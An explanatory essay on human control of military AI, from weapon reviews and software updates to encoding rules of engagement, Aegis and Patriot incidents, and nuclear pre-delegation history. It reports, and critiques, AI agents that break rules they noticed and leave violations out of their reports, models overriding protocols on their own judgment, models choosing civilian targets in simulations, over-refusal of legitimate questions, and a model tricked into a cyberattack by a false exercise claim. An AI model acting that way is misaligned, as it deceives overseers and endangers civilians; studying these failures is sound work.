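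Legal review covers more weapons, however. The American version applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including the ship's gun. Article 36 refers to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", which a government could read as including targeting software. But the protocol doesn't specify who must conduct the review. It also doesn't require governments to publish the result, so two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone without knowing it.

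Britain has joined the protocol, so it must carry out these reviews. It also has a military AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), whose standard is described by The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, as "appropriate human oversight". A wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate" human involvement. This wording leaves officials with much the same discretion as the American phrase, "appropriate" judgment, although it sounds stricter.

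JSP 936 differs more clearly in its scope, since it applies to AI throughout British defence and not only to weapons. It also makes a named Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation accountable for how that organisation applies the ministry's AI principles. This partly answers Sanders's worry that each person will assume someone else is responsible. But an officer inside the organisation that wants a system may find it hard to refuse. The American review covers fewer systems but gives the decision to people outside the service requesting the weapon. The Pentagon could combine the two by naming one accountable official for each targeting program and giving an outside body the power to reject the program.

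### Does approval still hold after a software update?

Senior officials approve one version of a weapon, but engineers may update its software every few weeks. Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Smaller changes still need tests to check that important safety features work as well as before. If an update adds a new mode of operation, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in that mode.

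The directive doesn't define "substantially", which makes a series of small updates hard to judge. Suppose each monthly update changes a drone's answers on 1% of a fixed set of test pictures, and every update affects different pictures. After a year, the drone will disagree with the approved version on 12% of them, although no single update looked important. The directive compares a modified weapon with the one that officials approved, so testers should compare each new version with the approved version, not just with the previous one.

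An update can also make a weapon more accurate overall but more dangerous to civilians. Suppose engineers test the drone on 1,000 pictures of tanks and 1,000 of buses. The approved version misses 100 tanks and mistakes 5 buses for tanks, making 105 errors. The update misses 60 tanks and mistakes 20 buses for tanks, making 80 errors. If leaders consider attacking a bus nine times as bad as missing a tank, the weighted total rises from 145 to 240. To catch this, officials could decide at the first review how many buses an updated drone can mistake for tanks before they must review it again.

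The directive requires proof before fielding that engineers can correct unintended behaviour promptly. When an enemy finds a new way to fool the drone, a quick update may save lives, but every hour cut from testing makes it more likely that the update causes another fault. A service could keep a standard set of automated tests ready and go back to the approved version if an update fails them. If neither version is safe, commanders can narrow the drone's permitted area or stop using it.

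A weapon that keeps learning during a mission is harder still to approve, because its behaviour can change before anyone has tested the new version. The Congressional Research Service explains that a change caused by machine learning would also require new tests. This favours weapons whose software stays fixed during operations, while engineers use data from those operations to prepare the next update.

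Approval can also become outdated even if the software doesn't change. A drone approved for desert fighting may need a new review before it goes to a wet farming region, because the directive treats a substantial change of surroundings like a change of algorithm. The commander who moves the drone therefore needs to know the limits of its approval. The service could store those limits in the drone, so that it wouldn't attack outside the approved region until someone with the right authority changed them.

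These safeguards don't apply to targeting software, which may change even faster. NSPM-11 orders agencies to adopt the newest commercial AI models more quickly, so the model that produces a list of targets could change several times a year. The memorandum has a general testing requirement, but the directive's retesting rules apply only to software that is part of a weapon. The Pentagon could still test each new model on a fixed set of past cases before officers rely on it, and tell them which kinds of target it gets wrong more often than the previous model did.

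## Can rules of engagement be written into software?

Some rules of engagement can be written into software. A drone's computer can check a boundary on a map, or whether a deadline has passed, at least as reliably as an officer can. It has no direct way to check whether a man with a rifle intends to fire, or whether destroying a tank is worth a farmer's life. Programmers can only program it to detect signs that usually accompany hostile intent or surrender, and those signs will sometimes be wrong.

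### Which rules can a machine check?

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a paper on AI agents in general, proposes four tests for whether software should enforce a rule while a system is running. The software must be able to observe the relevant event before the action happens, the rule must be definite enough for the software to reach an answer, people must be able to tolerate the interruption, and a later review must come too late to help. A strike always meets the last test because nobody can undo it.

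Limits on area, time, weapon type and number of attacks usually pass the other tests too. A limit on the class of target needs recognition software and a threshold for certainty, which leaders can set as they would for the white van. A drone can detect that it has lost contact with its operators, but leaders must decide what it does next. The enemy can get rid of it by jamming the radio if it is set to fly home, but nobody can tell it about a ceasefire if it is set to carry on.

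Hostile intent, surrender and proportionality are much less definite. Suppose a commander gives this order: "Until 18:00, attack enemy tanks in the valley that threaten the bridge. Spare crews who surrender, and keep clear of civilians." Programmers might turn it into six conditions, with invented figures:

| Words of the order | Condition the drone can test | A case the condition gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
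| "Until 18:00" | The clock will show a time before 18:00 at impact | A ceasefire at 17:30, if the radio link is down |
| "in the valley" | The target is inside a boundary on the map | A tank shelling the bridge from just outside the boundary |
| "enemy tanks" | The software is at least 95% sure of the tank's model, and no friendly identification signal replies | A captured tank with friendly soldiers inside |
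| "that threaten the bridge" | The tank is within 3 km of the bridge and moving towards it | A parked tank with its gun trained on the bridge |
| "crews who surrender" | The camera sees no white flag or raised hands | A crew that has surrendered by radio |
| "keep clear of civilians" | The camera sees nobody within 50 metres | A family in a cellar beside the road |

The conditions for time, area and type of tank lose fairly little of their meaning when written into software. The conditions for threat, surrender and civilians replace a judgment with something a camera can detect, and the enemy can learn what that is. The law of war forbids soldiers to fake surrender in order to attack, but a drone with these conditions would still spare any tank that flew a white flag.

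The drone attacks only if all six conditions hold, so a single wrong test result is enough to make it spare a tank it should attack. If each test is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the drone will wrongly spare about 11% of those tanks. But if a surrendering crew's tank meets every other condition, the crew is protected only by the test for surrender, which will be wrong 2% of the time.

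Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* describes three difficulties for any machine that has to follow such rules: rules come in many kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. "Clear of civilians", for example, means a greater distance for a large bomb than for a small warhead. Almost any fact could matter, too. If engineers have already blown up the bridge, no tank can threaten it, but none of the six conditions covers that.

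The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that rules of engagement suit military AI because they are concrete yet flexible. In the bridge order, however, the concrete parts are easy to code and much of the flexibility is left out. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, thinks armed forces may eventually need rules written for particular weapons instead of for their operators.

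### Why can a line on a map be hard to enforce?

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained programs to plan air strikes in a detailed wargame, under a rule of engagement that closed part of the airspace. Software could check before take-off whether the strike aircraft's planned route crossed the closed area, and rule out the plan if it did. It couldn't do this for the aircraft that went ahead to attack air defences, because their path depended on how the fight developed. The programs had to learn from simulated missions how often each kind of plan led those aircraft into closed airspace.

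Plans had to avoid closed airspace, keep crews alive and bring them home with enough fuel. A program with no built-in limits broke at least one of these rules in 44% of its test missions. Its scoring rewarded survival but included no direct penalty for entering closed airspace or running low on fuel, so the result mainly shows how a program behaves when rules are left out of its scoring.

The wording of a limit also mattered. One program had to keep violations to 5% on average. A program can meet that target and still break the rules far more often in one scenario, and in these tests the rate in a single scenario reached almost four times the limit. The researchers' own program had to stay within 5% in every scenario, and they estimated that it did. But a government that closes the airspace over a neutral country probably wants no violations at all, and a 5% limit would still allow them in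 one mission in twenty.

A program that always keeps its aircraft on the ground has a perfect safety record, which can hide its failure to use a safe plan that was available. Testers also need at least 59 missions in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks the rules in no more than 5% of missions.

### How do Aegis and Patriot use preset conditions?

Militaries have long used weapons that act on preset conditions. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces their American use to an air-dropped torpedo from the Second World War that homed in on sound. Air defence has the longest record of using more complicated conditions, because missiles can arrive before people have time to discuss a response.

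Aegis, the combat system on many American cruisers and destroyers, connects their radar, computers and missiles. Crews prepare sets of conditions in advance, called doctrine statements. One might cover any object that approaches the ship above a certain speed, below a certain height and within a certain range, and that sends no friendly identification signal. For the same conditions, the crew can choose how much the system does when an object meets them. In the more manual modes, the computer can prepare an engagement but a person must order the shot, which keeps a human in the loop. In the most automatic mode, Aegis fires unless someone stops it, which puts the human on the loop.

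Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at objects that meet its criteria unless the operator stops it. Automatic mode is mainly useful against ballistic missiles, which leave crews very little time to respond.

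### What went wrong in 1988 and 2003?

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers ordered them to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, reported that Aegis "was working exceptionally well" that day, although its displays could have been clearer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Officials had first said that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* describes sailors who misread the radar data under combat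 pressure and passed the errors to Rogers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the defence secretary approved the findings and withdrew an administrative censure.

An automatic rule might have saved the airliner, but only if it contained the right condition. The ship would not have fired under a rule that allowed fire only at diving aircraft, but it could have shot the airliner down sooner under a rule that covered anything approaching without a friendly military signal. Programmers could exempt aircraft that send a civilian code, although an enemy pilot can send one too.

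In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews twice shot down friendly jets. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border killed both crew members of a returning British Tornado after classifying the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot crews mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado. The table sets its findings beside those on the Vincennes.

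| Kind of fault | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and design | The radar data were right, but the displays could have been clearer | The battery lacked its own data links to other units, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed |
| Preset rules | The captain could fire on his own judgment of hostile intent | The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq |
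| Training | The inquiry called for research on how stress affects such crews | The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms |
| Human decision | Sailors misreported the aircraft's behaviour and the captain fired | The crew had about a minute and fired, although the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited |

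The Vincennes crew had good data and didn't use them properly, while the Patriot crew accepted a bad classification.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot relied heavily on automation and that its operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would still produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The same criteria might have worked well in a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, so whoever writes the criteria has to guess what kind of war the system will be used in.

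### Is software a better delegate than an officer?

Commanders already hand decisions to people they can't supervise, so the useful comparison is between the drone and an officer given the same order. The officer's main advantage is understanding the order's purpose. An officer who hears that the bridge is gone will realise there is no longer a reason to attack and will stop or ask for new orders, whereas the drone will keep attacking until 18:00.

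An officer must also refuse a clearly unlawful order. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a future robot should do the same. Some developers, including FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, argue instead for closed military models that never refuse, because today's models turn down many legitimate questions from soldiers who may be in danger. Their complaint is reasonable for a question about explosives, but a model that can also act must be able to decline an order to shoot prisoners, or something outside the model must block it.

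A fixed limit in software works like a soldier's refusal, and in one way it is stronger. An angry captain may talk a lieutenant into firing across a border, but arguing has no effect on a drone's programmed boundary. However, someone with access to the settings can remove that boundary for every drone at once. To get the same result from a hundred lieutenants, a captain would have to persuade each of them, and some might report it.

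Software is faster and more consistent than people. It applies the same distance in the twentieth hour of a battle as in the first, and lawyers can examine its conditions before anyone fights. But consistency also means that every machine running the software repeats the same error. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an officer misreads a new rule, and the same chance that programmers do. If a hundred officers read it independently, about two will get it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in 10,000. If a hundred drones share the programmers' version, there is a 2% chance that all hundred get it wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but a mass failure is far more likely with the drones. In practice, officers aren't fully independent either. The Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to trust the same computer.

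A language model might be able to interpret ordinary words as an officer does, but at a computer's speed. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) objects that if the model interprets the rules, authority moves to the model. In the simulations in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), a language model assigns each machine its rule of engagement during the mission and explains the choice in words, while conventional software keeps the machines within separate safety limits. A commander who used such a system would set those limits but would no longer write the rules of engagement.

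### Do language models obey the rules they receive?

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, American rules of engagement and military ethics. The best model answered about 95% correctly, and the weakest about 81%. But a model that can pick the correct definition of proportionality from a short list may still propose an excessive attack.

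In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models written rules for directing drones and ground robots around a simulated military checkpoint. For each command, software looked up the three rules with the closest wording, a model proposed actions, and the same model then checked the proposal in a separate step. One command was to send everything to the east gate immediately, although a rule required at least one machine at each gate. Some models obeyed and left other gates unguarded.

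The smallest model, Gemma-2B, handled all ten commands correctly. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command in three of the five categories, including the one that tested conflicts with the rules. Ten commands are too few to rank the models. A larger test should also examine two weak points in the design. A model may repeat its mistake when it checks its own work, and it may never receive an important rule whose wording doesn't resemble the command's.

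*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the law of war rather than on written rules of engagement, using 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Military lawyers turned the law into checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of the cases where a legal limit applied, and the small Llama-3.2-3B in 31%. Compressing the small model, as an army might do to fit it on a drone, reduced its compliance to 7.5%. Models that mentioned the relevant limits more often also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think most violations came from failing to notice a limit. Reasoning step by step raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it. These scores measure agreement with a checklist, and for proportionality the checklist already settles much of what lawyers argue about.

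AI agents can notice a rule and still break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models on realistic civilian work in which finishing the job meant overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. Almost all the violations came after the agent had seen the rule, and in most of the runs that the researchers judged, the agent had written it down. The agents' final reports often omitted the violation. The agents also broke the same rules more often when they appeared in workplace documents than when the user stated them. A military system with this habit would tend to favour a captain's latest order over a standing rule from a higher headquarters, even though the standing rule outranks the order.

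More advanced models do better. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), leading models passed at least 93% of tests on resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, but they sometimes broke a rule when they judged that doing so was harmless. In one medical task, a surgeon told the model to shock a patient who had a guide wire in a vein. Three leading models refused, but in 89% of their runs they then broke the protocol in another way, by ordering the wire out so that they could give the shock. Rules of engagement often ban lawful attacks for political reasons that soldiers aren't told. A model that assesses harm for itself could judge that breaking such a ban is harmless.

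Other tests measure what models choose to attack more than whether they obey. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which older models played six countries and picked from a list of 30 actions. The models struck at least one purely civilian target in 17% to 67% of the runs, depending on the model. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models often marked civilians and surrendering soldiers as targets in drone images, although it didn't specifically evaluate compliance with the law of war.

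### Can a commander's authority be built into the machine?

If a model might not follow a rule it has been given, engineers can put the rule somewhere the model can't override it. C4ISRNET's *The United Kingdom to code human control into war robots* (2018) described a similar approach as almost "human-in-the-code", because people exercised control through how they designed and programmed the weapon. Proposals from 2026 explain in more detail how this might work.

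Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises before anyone can intervene. If a drone acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react, the commander is accountable for a decision they never made. Oktenli proposes putting a permission check outside the AI model, ideally on its own hardware. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a set time for permission and abort if none arrived. It could move a camera without permission, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's approval.

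A check separate from the model would help against deception. In 2025, attackers got an AI model to carry out most of a cyberattack by convincing it that it was taking part in an authorised exercise. They couldn't have persuaded a separate check in this way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's output just before it becomes an action and blocks whatever breaks a precise rule. *Policy Cards* (2025) gives an example for a mission-planning assistant, in which the software refuses any autonomous attack and refers every choice of target to a person.

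The lock's checks are only as reliable as the information it uses. It can check the time and the drone's position with its own clock and receiver, but it can't distinguish a tank from a tractor without its own recognition software. If it relies on the model's label instead, it will let the drone attack a tractor that the model has mislabelled as a tank. Oktenli also warns that many steps that look harmless can add up to a harmful result. He proposes matching the required approval to the importance of the target, but by the time a commander is asked to approve an attack, the earlier steps may have left little to decide.

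Aborting is also the wrong default for some weapons, such as a ship's defensive gun, because the ship may be destroyed if the gun waits too long to fire. A hunting drone that waits too long only misses its chance to hit a tank. Leaders would therefore have to choose the default for each task.

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that a last-minute check should not be the main form of control, because software may already have narrowed the choices by then. They want constraints and weights to shape the system's behaviour throughout a mission. Their model sorts behaviour by how quickly it changes, from slow elements such as the commander's intent and policy limits to fast ones such as reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), acts on the system's activity, A(f), to produce its governed behaviour, S(f), where f is the frequency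 of change. The function preserves the slow elements and strengthens or weakens the fast ones to suit the situation.

This addresses the early choices that a lock might miss, but speed of change is a poor guide to importance. A crew can surrender in seconds, and the attack must then stop, whatever the mission's long-term goals. Weights also allow trade-offs, so a large enough military gain could outweigh a rule meant to be absolute. Annett and Giordano include constraints as well as weights, but report no tests. The surrender rule would have to be a constraint, and the camera would still have to recognise the surrender.

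*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent as clauses that a computer can execute, with a legal officer reviewing them. Some types of attack would have several locks, each requiring a different officer's approval. The proposal also ties a weapon's legal review to a registered version of its AI model, which would make it harder to use a software update under an old approval.

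A lawyer can confirm that a clause reads "within 3 km of the bridge and moving towards it", but not that the commander would have wanted every attack it allows. A force could check this before the mission by running the clauses on a few hundred past or invented cases and asking the commander to decide the same cases without seeing the results. Where the results differ from the commander's decisions, programmers can rewrite the clause. If they keep differing on surrender, the commander could leave that decision to a person, or forbid the drone to attack where surrender is likely.

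## What does nuclear command show about authority given in advance?

Governments with nuclear weapons faced an extreme version of the choice a commander makes before sending out a drone. If leaders must approve every use, an enemy can disable the whole force by cutting their communications. The alternative is pre-delegation, which means giving permission in advance for a subordinate or a machine to act when stated conditions arise. The subordinate or machine must then judge whether those conditions have arisen. American presidents secretly pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons from the 1950s, and historians can now read many of the documents.

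### What is the always/never problem?

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has studied nuclear command for some thirty years, told the US Senate that an "always/never dilemma" is central to it (Feaver 2017, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Leaders want their weapons always to work when they properly order an attack, because an enemy who thought a surprise strike could disable the arsenal would have a reason to strike first. They also want the weapons never to go off by accident or without authority, because a single explosion could start a nuclear war.

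Measures that help prevent unauthorised launches tend to make valid orders less likely to be carried out, and vice versa. As an invented example, suppose an officer has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to launch a missile without orders, and a 2% chance of failing to carry out a valid order. If two officers must act together, and their errors are independent, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in a million. But the chance that a valid order fails rises to about 4%, because a failure by either officer is enough to stop the launch.

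Feaver warns that a nuclear arsenal that fails "impotent" could invite the attack it was supposed to deter, so its designers can't treat inaction as the safe default.

### How do people and devices share the task?

The United States uses several safeguards to control the use of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains that only the president can order their use, so authority is withheld at the most senior level. Launch crews check codes to confirm that an order is genuine. Under the two-person rule, nobody may work alone with a weapon or its launch controls. In an underground missile control centre, for example, two officers must turn their keys together.

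Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon inert until somebody enters the right code. Sensors inside a warhead prevent a nuclear explosion unless the weapon first goes through the physical sequence of a real attack, such as a particular spin and change of altitude.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential authority | A general who decides to start a nuclear war | The president decides badly |
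| Authentication codes | A forged order | A genuine order rests on a false warning |
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | Both people share a plan or a mistake |
| Permissive action link | A thief, or a soldier without the code | Someone with the code misuses it |
| Sensors in the warhead | An explosion after a crash or a fall | Someone launches the weapon deliberately |

Feaver thinks the devices matter less than the rules for using them, and the rules less than the people. A lock is only as good as the system that decides who receives the code. Past reviews found equipment faults, but more often they found that staff had misread a rule or quietly worked around a cumbersome one. He describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to evade them, perhaps without their superiors' knowledge. An army that required a general's approval for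 every drone attack could easily have the same problem. A unit that kept losing targets while waiting for approval might start sharing a password or describe each attack as self-defence.

### Who should hold the means of use?

Feaver also distinguishes assertive control from delegative control. Under assertive control, leaders keep the means of using the weapons, such as the unlocking codes, until they decide to hand them over. Under delegative control, subordinates hold usable weapons and follow rules about when to use them.

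Assertive control protects against a rogue or confused officer, but an enemy may defeat it by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. Delegative control survives such an attack but carries a higher risk of unauthorised or mistaken use. Narang (2020) notes that some states can't accept a force that would fail in the worst case, and that they may change their arrangements as a crisis develops. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that it is dangerous to let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, because somebody might use one even though neither side had crossed an established red line.

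The same choice applies to a drone, which can either wait for an officer's permission before each attack or carry its permission with it.

### What did Eisenhower allow his commanders to do?

In 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. These were his first such instructions, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands. Strategic Air Command controlled the long-range bombers and missiles.

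The authority applied only when there was no time to get the president's decision or no way to reach him. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions, explains that the instructions described major attacks so that a border skirmish could not lead to a nuclear response. The examples included a submarine launching missiles at the United States and a major assault on an area abroad occupied by large American forces. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could contact the president or a successor. A February 1957 draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and to necessary military targets.

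A commander's authority depended on where the weapons would explode. The table follows the National Security Archive's description of a summary that national security adviser McGeorge Bundy prepared for President Lyndon Johnson in 1964.

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What the commander may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers are approaching, or a submarine is about to launch missiles at the United States | Not if the commander judges that the delay would be excessive | The bombers or the submarine |
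| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas | Yes, with every effort that doesn't endanger the command | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Yes, with the same effort | Soviet territory, on the orders of the head of Strategic Air Command |

Bundy attributed the looser rule in the first row to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a much less serious decision when they would hit only military forces.

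Eisenhower kept revising the wording. In 1958 he said that giving authority to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out", and he didn't want senior commanders to pass their authority down without his approval. He insisted that a commander who relied on an attack on the United States as grounds for acting must know that the attack had really happened. He also asked Thomas Gates, then deputy defence secretary, to meet the commanders in person and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.

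The instructions still left much to judgment. Burr notes that, apart from a reference to missiles, they didn't distinguish conventional attacks on forces overseas from nuclear ones. If Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but American war planners already expected early nuclear use in Europe.

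### Why did presidents keep it secret?

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that secrecy also has a military purpose. Knowing that some pre-delegation exists may convince an enemy that it can't disable the arsenal by killing the president, but if the enemy knows the details, it may find a way to defeat the arrangement.

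Secrecy also protected presidents from awkward questions. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, although he had renewed it that March. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson didn't correct the record. Evidence that the instructions existed became public only in the 1980s, and the first documents only in 1998.

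### How did later presidents try to narrow it?

Bundy warned President John F. Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action, and unable to reach him, could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left the instructions in force, including during the Cuban missile crisis. A few months after the crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson renew the instructions.

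Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the earlier version. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country had launched it. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended letting commanders choose a limited response against the country responsible, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson that the old version "was dangerous." Johnson approved the change the next day.

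The fault was easy to see, and the head of the Marine Corps had already objected when the main war plan of 1960 included China whether or not it had done anything. A later version of that plan let the president spare individual countries, but the emergency instructions of 1964 apparently didn't give commanders the same explicit option. Burr finds it unclear why correcting the instructions took so long. Secrecy probably contributed, since even the people who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command could not freely discuss pre-delegation. An army that keeps a drone's attack rules from its own testers and lawyers could leave a similar fault in place for years.

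Feaver and Geers cite a report that the United States planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of these permissions, but the analyst Bruce Blair found that pre-delegation continued at least until the late 1980s. In 1998, unnamed sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said some elements of pre-delegation still existed. The public doesn't know whether any remain today.

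### What carries over to military AI?

The most useful precedent is how Eisenhower varied commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons according to the consequences. Commanders had the most freedom against bombers and submarines, where they had little time and few civilians were nearby. They had to try harder to reach the president before attacking anything on land. The same reasoning supports letting a machine fire at incoming missiles but not at whoever launched them.

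Defensive action also tends to require fewer facts. Feaver and Geers compare nuclear and cyber operations and conclude that any pre-delegation in cyberspace will probably be for defence. A defender can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, but retaliation requires knowing the attacker's identity, which investigators may take months to establish. The orders that Johnson changed in 1968 were flawed because they prescribed a response without requiring anyone to identify the attacker. Defensive systems still have to recognise what they are shooting at, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed.

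Automated defence can give leaders more time for the decisions they have not delegated. Feaver suggests that better missile defences could let a president assess an attack before responding, and he considers measures that provide such time among the best investments in nuclear command. If a fleet's guns can shoot down the first missiles automatically, its government has less reason to give commanders advance authority to counterattack.

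Eisenhower's permission also ended when communications returned. A drone could follow the same rule by suspending its attack and requesting new orders whenever the radio link came back. Its original orders would still need an expiry time, in case the enemy kept jamming the link.

Coded locks are harder to combine with pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who may have to act after losing all contact must already have everything needed for a valid launch order. Such a lock can't stop that commander, and the people further down the chain can't tell a permitted order from an unauthorised one. Similarly, a drone that is supposed to keep fighting while the enemy jams its radio can't depend on a lock that needs a radio message to open, so it has to carry the unlock code on board.

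The warhead's sensors suggest a partial solution. A separate hardware check, like the one Oktenli proposes, could arm the drone only inside a permitted area and for a limited time, without waiting for a message. The enemy might still deceive the check with false satellite signals, but it would make the drone much harder for a thief to use, or for an officer to use outside that area.

### Where does the comparison break down?

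Eisenhower had thousands of nuclear weapons but gave his instructions to only a handful of people. Gates could meet each of them and discuss cases the document didn't cover. Nobody can do that with every junior officer who launches drones, and a drone receives only the literal instructions. Feaver and Geers say that pre-delegation depends on commanders who honour its terms with "complete integrity". Software won't deliberately violate those terms, but it can't be relied on to detect when an order no longer serves its purpose.

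Safeguards on military AI also have more chances to fail, because armies use drones and targeting software every day, whereas no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Suppose a safeguard fails once in a million decisions. A nuclear force might never have a failure, but a drone force that makes 10,000 targeting decisions a day would have one about every 100 days. "Never" is therefore an unrealistic standard for most military AI, and leaders have to decide how many failures they will accept.

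One advantage of constant use is that armies can measure how well their rules work. Investigators can compare a drone's targets with what it actually hit. The nuclear record contains hardly any such evidence, and the absence of a disaster doesn't prove that Eisenhower's instructions were safe. If they had carried a 1% chance of disaster each year, the country would still have had about a 74% chance of getting through thirty years without one.

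Nuclear locks also differ from software limits on drones. A permissive action link physically blocks the firing mechanism, so an enemy has to get hold of the weapon to tamper with it. Limits that exist only in software can disappear from every drone at once, even through a faulty update. Putting the most important limits in hardware would prevent this but make them slow to correct. In 1968 the Pentagon could send commanders new instructions within weeks, whereas an army that found a similar fault in a drone's circuits might have to recall every drone.

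Differences in speed make some comparisons with nuclear command misleading. Feaver and Geers note that a nuclear commander would usually have had enough warning to think before responding, but a cyberattack may do its damage before anyone can examine it. They expect some automated defence against cyberattacks to be unavoidable. Automation removes the commander whose judgment Eisenhower relied on, so the conditions set in advance must be much more exact than his, with numerical thresholds in place of terms like "major assault" that a general could interpret.

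### What have governments promised about AI and nuclear weapons?

Feaver told the Senate that engineers had for decades been able to remove people from the launch sequence, and that every generation of leaders had recognised that doing so would be foolhardy. President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a similar position when they met on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

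The statement covers the decision, but doesn't define human control or mention the software that informs the decision. A president could approve a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles and still comply with its wording.

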